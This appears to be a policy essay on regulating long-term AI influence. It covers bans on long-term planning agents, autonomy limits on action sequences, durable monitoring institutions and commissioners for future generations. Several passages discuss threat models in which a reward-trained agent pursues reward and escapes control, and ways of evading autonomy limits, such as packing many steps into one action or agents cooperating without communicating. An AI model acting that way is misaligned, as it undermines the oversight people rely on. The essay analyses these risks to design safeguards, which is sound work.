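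Cohen and colleagues expect testing to fail, so they want regulators to act before anyone builds a long-term planning agent. They propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build one.

The weakest step in Cohen and colleagues' argument is the inference that an agent trained with rewards will want reward. Evolution shaped people to have children, yet they often choose not to, and an agent could similarly learn to value the task itself or to defer to its operators. But if nobody can test for the motive and a mistake would be irreversible, even a moderate chance of escape may justify a ban.

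### Where to draw the line

A ban on long-term planning agents needs a definition that inspectors can apply. "Far more effectively than humans" is hard to measure for plans that take decades, and "sufficiently capable" sets no threshold. A recommender tuned to retain users is rewarded for later effects but may not plan at all, so the ban would probably not cover it.

Regulators often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with no long-term plans, took about 4 × 10²⁵. A smaller model could stay below the threshold and still become a much better planner by doing more computation while it works on a task.

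Limiting that later computation is difficult too. Several copies of an agent can search for a plan in parallel, and one agent can store results for another. An agent can also keep training on its own best plans, so that it later reaches them with little computation.

Osogami therefore proposes regulating how long an agent can act without human involvement. Developers would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent can take, a limit on how many it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, regulators may allow sequences of T actions once enough evidence shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. An agent that reached its limit would stop or consult a person.

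This approach is appealing because an agent can count its own actions, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world. But the count can be misleading. An email to one colleague and an email to ten million voters each count as one action, and a developer could put a thousand steps into one program and count it once. Osogami would count only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, which leaves regulators to decide how much weight to give each effect.

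The larger gap concerns assistants. Someone who asks 500 questions a year receives 5,000 answers over ten years, but if she sends a new message after every answer, the assistant may never take more than one action in a row. An autonomy limit could therefore restrain a planning agent without affecting the savings assistant. Osogami's concern is human extinction, so this gap is less a flaw in the proposal than a reason not to rely on it to limit slow influence.

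Extending the limit in small steps has the same weakness as yearly audits that compare each result only with the previous one. If the damage from long sequences takes ten years to appear, a few months of good results at each step can't rule it out, but waiting ten years at every step would amount to a ban.

Both proposals are also hard to enforce. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that the agent finishes within the limit or shuts down, but concedes that this won't stop people who set out to evade it. The law could punish them afterwards. He has no solution for agents that happen to work together without communicating, each within its own limit. A country also can't enforce a ban on building long-term planners outside its borders, and a developer who expects rivals to break the ban has a reason to break it first.

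Obeying these limits would also have drawbacks, because a good long-term planner could be valuable for designing a vaccine programme or rebuilding a power grid. Osogami accepts that his approach would slow the growth of agents' autonomy, and says this is the intention. If an agent needed 5,000 actions to design part of a grid and had to consult an engineer after every 50, ten-minute reviews would take the engineer about 17 hours, which is reasonable for a power grid. The same rule applied to an agent that runs errands for a million households would require a huge number of reviewers, and most of them would soon approve whatever they saw.

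## Institutions that could keep watch for decades

Audits and limits on autonomy protect people from slow change only if somebody is still comparing the results with the starting point decades later. Few products, companies or governments last that long, so an institution that tracks change across generations would have to outlive the systems it monitors. Facebook is a little over twenty years old, and ChatGPT is four.

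### What a lasting monitor would need

Monitors most urgently need a record of what people believed and did before an AI system reached them. It is largely too late to start such a record for chatbots in rich countries, but existing studies can fill part of the gap. Britain's Millennium Cohort Study has followed about 19,000 children born around 2000, and interviewed them at 17, about four years before ChatGPT's release. If its researchers add questions about AI to later interviews, they will have a baseline that no new study could obtain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that adoption in the global South lags far behind, so monitors could still collect proper baselines there.

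The monitor also needs copies of the models, which are cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but that may be much less than a generation. Many countries require publishers to give the national library a copy of each book, and developers could deposit models in a similar way, under much tighter security. The deposit should include the model's hidden instructions and the software that runs it, along with a large sample of its answers in case nobody can run it in 2050.

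Survey questions have to stay the same, which is difficult. The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. In 2021 the pandemic forced it to replace most face-to-face interviews with online questionnaires, and its staff warned that some apparent changes in opinion might come from the new method. When a question becomes outdated, a monitor can ask both the old and new versions for a few years to learn how answers to the two compare.

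Suppose all this costs $10 million a year. An endowment that earns 3% a year after inflation would need about $330 million to pay for it indefinitely. A levy on AI companies would need no upfront sum, but if it were capped at a share of profit, a company that reports a loss would pay nothing, however many people it influences. This is the case under the DSA, where the European Commission charges large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for their supervision.

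Finally, someone must be able to act on the results. A law could set out the steps in advance, based on how much further a system's users have moved than a comparison group:

| Difference | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | Explain the difference publicly |
| 0.1 SD | Withdraw the feature responsible in some regions, while researchers check whether the difference shrinks |
| 0.2 SD | Pause the feature everywhere or return to an archived version |

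With about 6,300 people in each group, the monitor would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A pause should start with one feature in a few regions, because a full pause would take an assistant away from a billion people, and a regulator with no milder option would probably never use it. The trial of X's feed suggested that rolling back a system does not undo its effects on users. The early steps therefore matter most, even though low thresholds will cause some false alarms.

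### A benefits agency hands over its decisions

A monitor also has to follow who makes decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, track decisive coalitions over many years, and test whether people could take decisions back from AI systems. They also want researchers to evaluate how AI systems affect human decision-making, just as they already evaluate the systems' safety and capabilities.

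A hypothetical agency decides 120,000 disability claims a year. Each claim takes an official 40 minutes, so the work comes to 80,000 hours a year, or 50 full-time jobs of 1,600 hours. Panels of three officials hear appeals and decide by majority. The agency now wants an AI system to do most of this work.

A minimum standard for human participation could be that no panel can refuse an appeal without an official's vote. A three-member panel could then include one AI system but not two, because two would form a majority without an official. For first decisions, the agency could let the software grant claims on its own but not refuse them.

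Officials can satisfy such a rule just by signing. If they spent two minutes on each file instead of 40, two or three people could sign for the whole country. The rule would also have to set a minimum for the time officials spend on a refusal, or for how well they catch faulty recommendations planted among the real ones.

Long-term tracking would show whether the humans in these decisions still had any real part in them.

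| | 2026 | 2029 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who can decide a claim unaided | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Human time per refusal | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to decide one month's claims without the software | 1 month | 1.7 months | 10 months |

Losing five to seven officials a year would look like ordinary savings, but by 2034 the agency could not switch the software off without leaving sick people unpaid for months.

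The agency could test whether it can restore human decisions by turning the software off in one region for two weeks every year and recording the backlog and the mistakes. To be able to clear a month's claims within three months, it would need to keep 17 trained officials. They could decide a random third of all claims throughout the year without seeing the software's advice. This would keep them in practice and give the agency a comparison group, so a gradual rise in the software's refusals would stand out.

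Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such checks. From 2015 the government largely automated its demands for repayment of benefits, using averaged income figures that officials would previously have checked. It sent wrong demands to hundreds of thousands of people before it abandoned the method in late 2019. The scheme ran for four years even though the calculation was simple arithmetic and people complained from the start.

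Human participation also has drawbacks. If the software turned out to be faster and more accurate than officials, a third of claimants would get worse service so that the agency could keep its skills. This insurance is easier to justify for disability payments than for parking permits. Moon and Boudreaux likewise want the minimum level of human participation to vary with how much legitimacy and reversibility matter in each field.

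### Studies and statistics that have lasted

Some institutions have measured the same population for most of a century. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 with 5,209 adults in one Massachusetts town, and helped establish high blood pressure and cholesterol as causes of heart disease. Around 1970 the American government planned to stop funding the study, and the study's director kept it going with private donations until public money returned. The researchers began recruiting participants' children in 1971 and their grandchildren in 2002. An institution monitoring AI influence would also need to add new generations.

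Britain's 1946 birth cohort started as a single survey of maternity care. Researchers went on to follow 5,362 of the babies, who turned 80 in 2026. Scientists have used the data to answer questions that nobody could have listed in 1946, which is encouraging for people monitoring AI, who can't predict where its influence will appear.

Both studies began small and produced useful results early. The American National Children's Study, by contrast, set out to follow 100,000 children from before birth to age 21. The National Institutes of Health closed it in 2014, after it had cost more than $1 billion and enrolled only about 5,000 children in its pilot phase. A monitor of AI systems would be wise to start with a survey it is sure it can afford and expand later.

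National statistical offices have an even longer record. Sweden has compiled population statistics since 1749. Governments keep these offices because they need the figures to collect taxes and plan schools. Laws in many countries protect the staff from political pressure, but this protection can fail. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced officials responsible for the inflation index, and for years afterwards the official rate was far below independent estimates. When Canada's government made the long census form voluntary for 2011, the chief statistician resigned in protest, and the response rate fell from about 94% to 69%. A new government restored the compulsory form in 2016, but the gap in the 2011 data remains.

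A statistical office could run the surveys needed to monitor slow influence, at fairly low cost. But it has no power over the companies involved, and people may not want a government office to record their political and moral views every year.

### Commissioners for people not yet born

Several countries have appointed officials to defend the interests of future generations. These officials have worked mainly on the environment and public policy, but their history shows what happens to watchdogs with different amounts of power.

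Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. It could examine any bill and give an opinion on it. According to the commission's own account, available from the World Future Council (2016), it could also initiate bills. Its strongest power was to delay bills, because it was entitled to enough time to prepare an opinion. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that the commissioner rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, because a delay risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". The commission ended in 2006 after one term. Members of the Knesset objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work.

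Hungary's parliament elected a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand documents and go to court to stop environmental damage. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged the country's ombudsmen into one office. The post became a deputy position with fewer independent powers.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The Commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations. The bodies must follow these or publicly explain why they won't. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway that the Commissioner had opposed, although the cost of over £1 billion was also one of the government's stated reasons.

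*Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the law's first ten years. Witnesses repeatedly complained of the law's "lack of teeth", and several pointed out that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Others, including health bodies, defended the cooperative approach and feared that stricter enforcement would make organisations focus on compliance. The committee suggested letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges.

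It also found that an accounting rule stopped the Commissioner from saving money for future reviews, and called this unacceptable. It recommended that the next government consider having the Senedd, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the Commissioner. A monitor of AI systems would need similar protection, especially if a government used those systems itself.

The Welsh experience also supports keeping survey questions stable. Many witnesses criticised the national indicators, but the Commissioner argued against continually revising them because nobody could then assess progress. The committee agreed, but was dissatisfied with how little public bodies use the indicators, since even good measurements do little good if nobody has to respond to them.

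Israel and Hungary gave their watchdogs more power than Wales gave its Commissioner, and later removed or weakened them, while Wales kept its post. Three cases can't prove that the extra power was the reason, since Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution and Israel's commission may have suffered from having no public following. Still, a single body that both measured AI's influence and could halt a popular product would have powerful enemies who would want to stop its measurements. Separating the two jobs seems safer. A statistical office could collect the data under a permanent law, and a regulator that companies already have to obey could enforce the thresholds. The data collection would then continue even if a government later weakened the regulator.

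### What international bodies can do

AI companies operate across borders, so an international monitor is appealing. The closest existing body is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members who serve for three years. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military field. Slow social influence fits within this mandate, although the resolution does not mention it.

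The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers part of the subject under the name "epistemic erosion", a gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The panel concedes that existing evidence consists of snapshots and does not capture the "cumulative trajectory" from individual conversations to effects on society.

The panel is poorly placed to supply that evidence because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does much the same, but it could draw on records such as Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Keeling began them in 1958, thirty years before the IPCC was founded, and a shortage of money interrupted them in 1964. No comparable record exists of AI's influence on what people believe.

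The UN panel's future is also uncertain. It relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the General Assembly may decide in the session that starts in September 2027 whether to continue it. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. The resolution gives the panel no power to demand data from companies or to order a pause.

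Sudden dangers also take up some of the UN panel's attention. Its first thematic brief covered the break-in at Hugging Face and the risk of losing control of AI agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On the day the panel released the brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN Secretary-General noted a call to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would also need thresholds for measured effects on people, because a recommender system could influence them for 25 years without becoming any more capable.

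National AI institutes have more technical staff than the UN panel, but their priorities can change quickly. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. Neither institute could be relied on to run a study until 2050.

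### Monitors that depend on AI

A monitor that compares millions of answers over decades will have to use AI to sort them, and perhaps to translate surveys and draft reports. It may rent the software from a company it monitors. If the sorting model acquires the same slant as the systems being monitored, the monitor will wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) discusses how an institution run by advanced AI could keep its systems from drifting from their original goals. The institution could frequently reset them to a tested state, have other AI systems re-test those that need to work for a long time, and settle difficult questions by a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds.

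Voting works well against random errors. If three models each miss a slanted answer 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will miss it only 2.8% of the time. But the vote is no better than a single model if all three have the same blind spot. That is a danger here, since the Oxford researchers found that models from different companies shifted people's posts in similar directions.

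The monitor therefore needs people to check a random sample. Checking 1,000 answers at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and gives the share of slanted answers to within about three percentage points. The readers' standards may have drifted, so the sample should include archived answers with the dates removed. The monitor could also run its original sorting model alongside the newest one. People could then check the answers that the two models sort differently, since the disagreement alone wouldn't show which model was wrong.

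Dependence can also be financial. The UN resolution encourages private companies to support its panel, provided the contributions are public. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same organisation, but it doesn't exclude employees of AI companies. Disclosure helps outsiders notice a problem, but it protects the panel less than a compulsory levy would, because companies can't withdraw a levy when they dislike the findings.

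### Safeguards that outlast their reasons

Resetting AI monitors to their original state would prevent drift, but they would keep judging people by the values of whoever set them up. Qiu and colleagues feared that retraining could lock in beliefs by accident, whereas resetting the monitors would do so deliberately. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI could make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years. It does not claim that anyone will build an institution to do this, and it points out that some stability may be crucial if people want liberal democracy to survive.

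A simple alarm for changes in values could cause trouble within a few decades. Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriage in 1996, and 70% did in 2021. A monitor set up in 1996 to protect existing values would have flagged this as a serious shift. A comparison group could have shown whether some technology caused the change, but not whether anyone should have stopped it.

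Constitutions raise the same problem. *Four Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) identifies two concerns about long-lasting constitutions: they may leave later generations worse off, and they may limit those generations' right to govern themselves. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years, arguing that the dead have no right to bind the living. James Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age.

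Lawmakers could make the AI monitoring record permanent but let the thresholds expire unless renewed. Later generations would inherit the surveys and archived models and decide for themselves which changes to prevent. The main objection is that they would decide after decades of living with these systems. People who had grown fond of their assistants might let the limits lapse without much thought, and companies could wait for the expiry date.

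A compulsory vote every 20 years would reduce this risk if the existing limits stayed in force until a majority changed them. Before voting, members of parliament could read records of what people wanted when the limits began and how the systems' answers had changed since. They might still choose badly, or be influenced by the systems, but a company that wanted weaker limits would have to argue for them in public.
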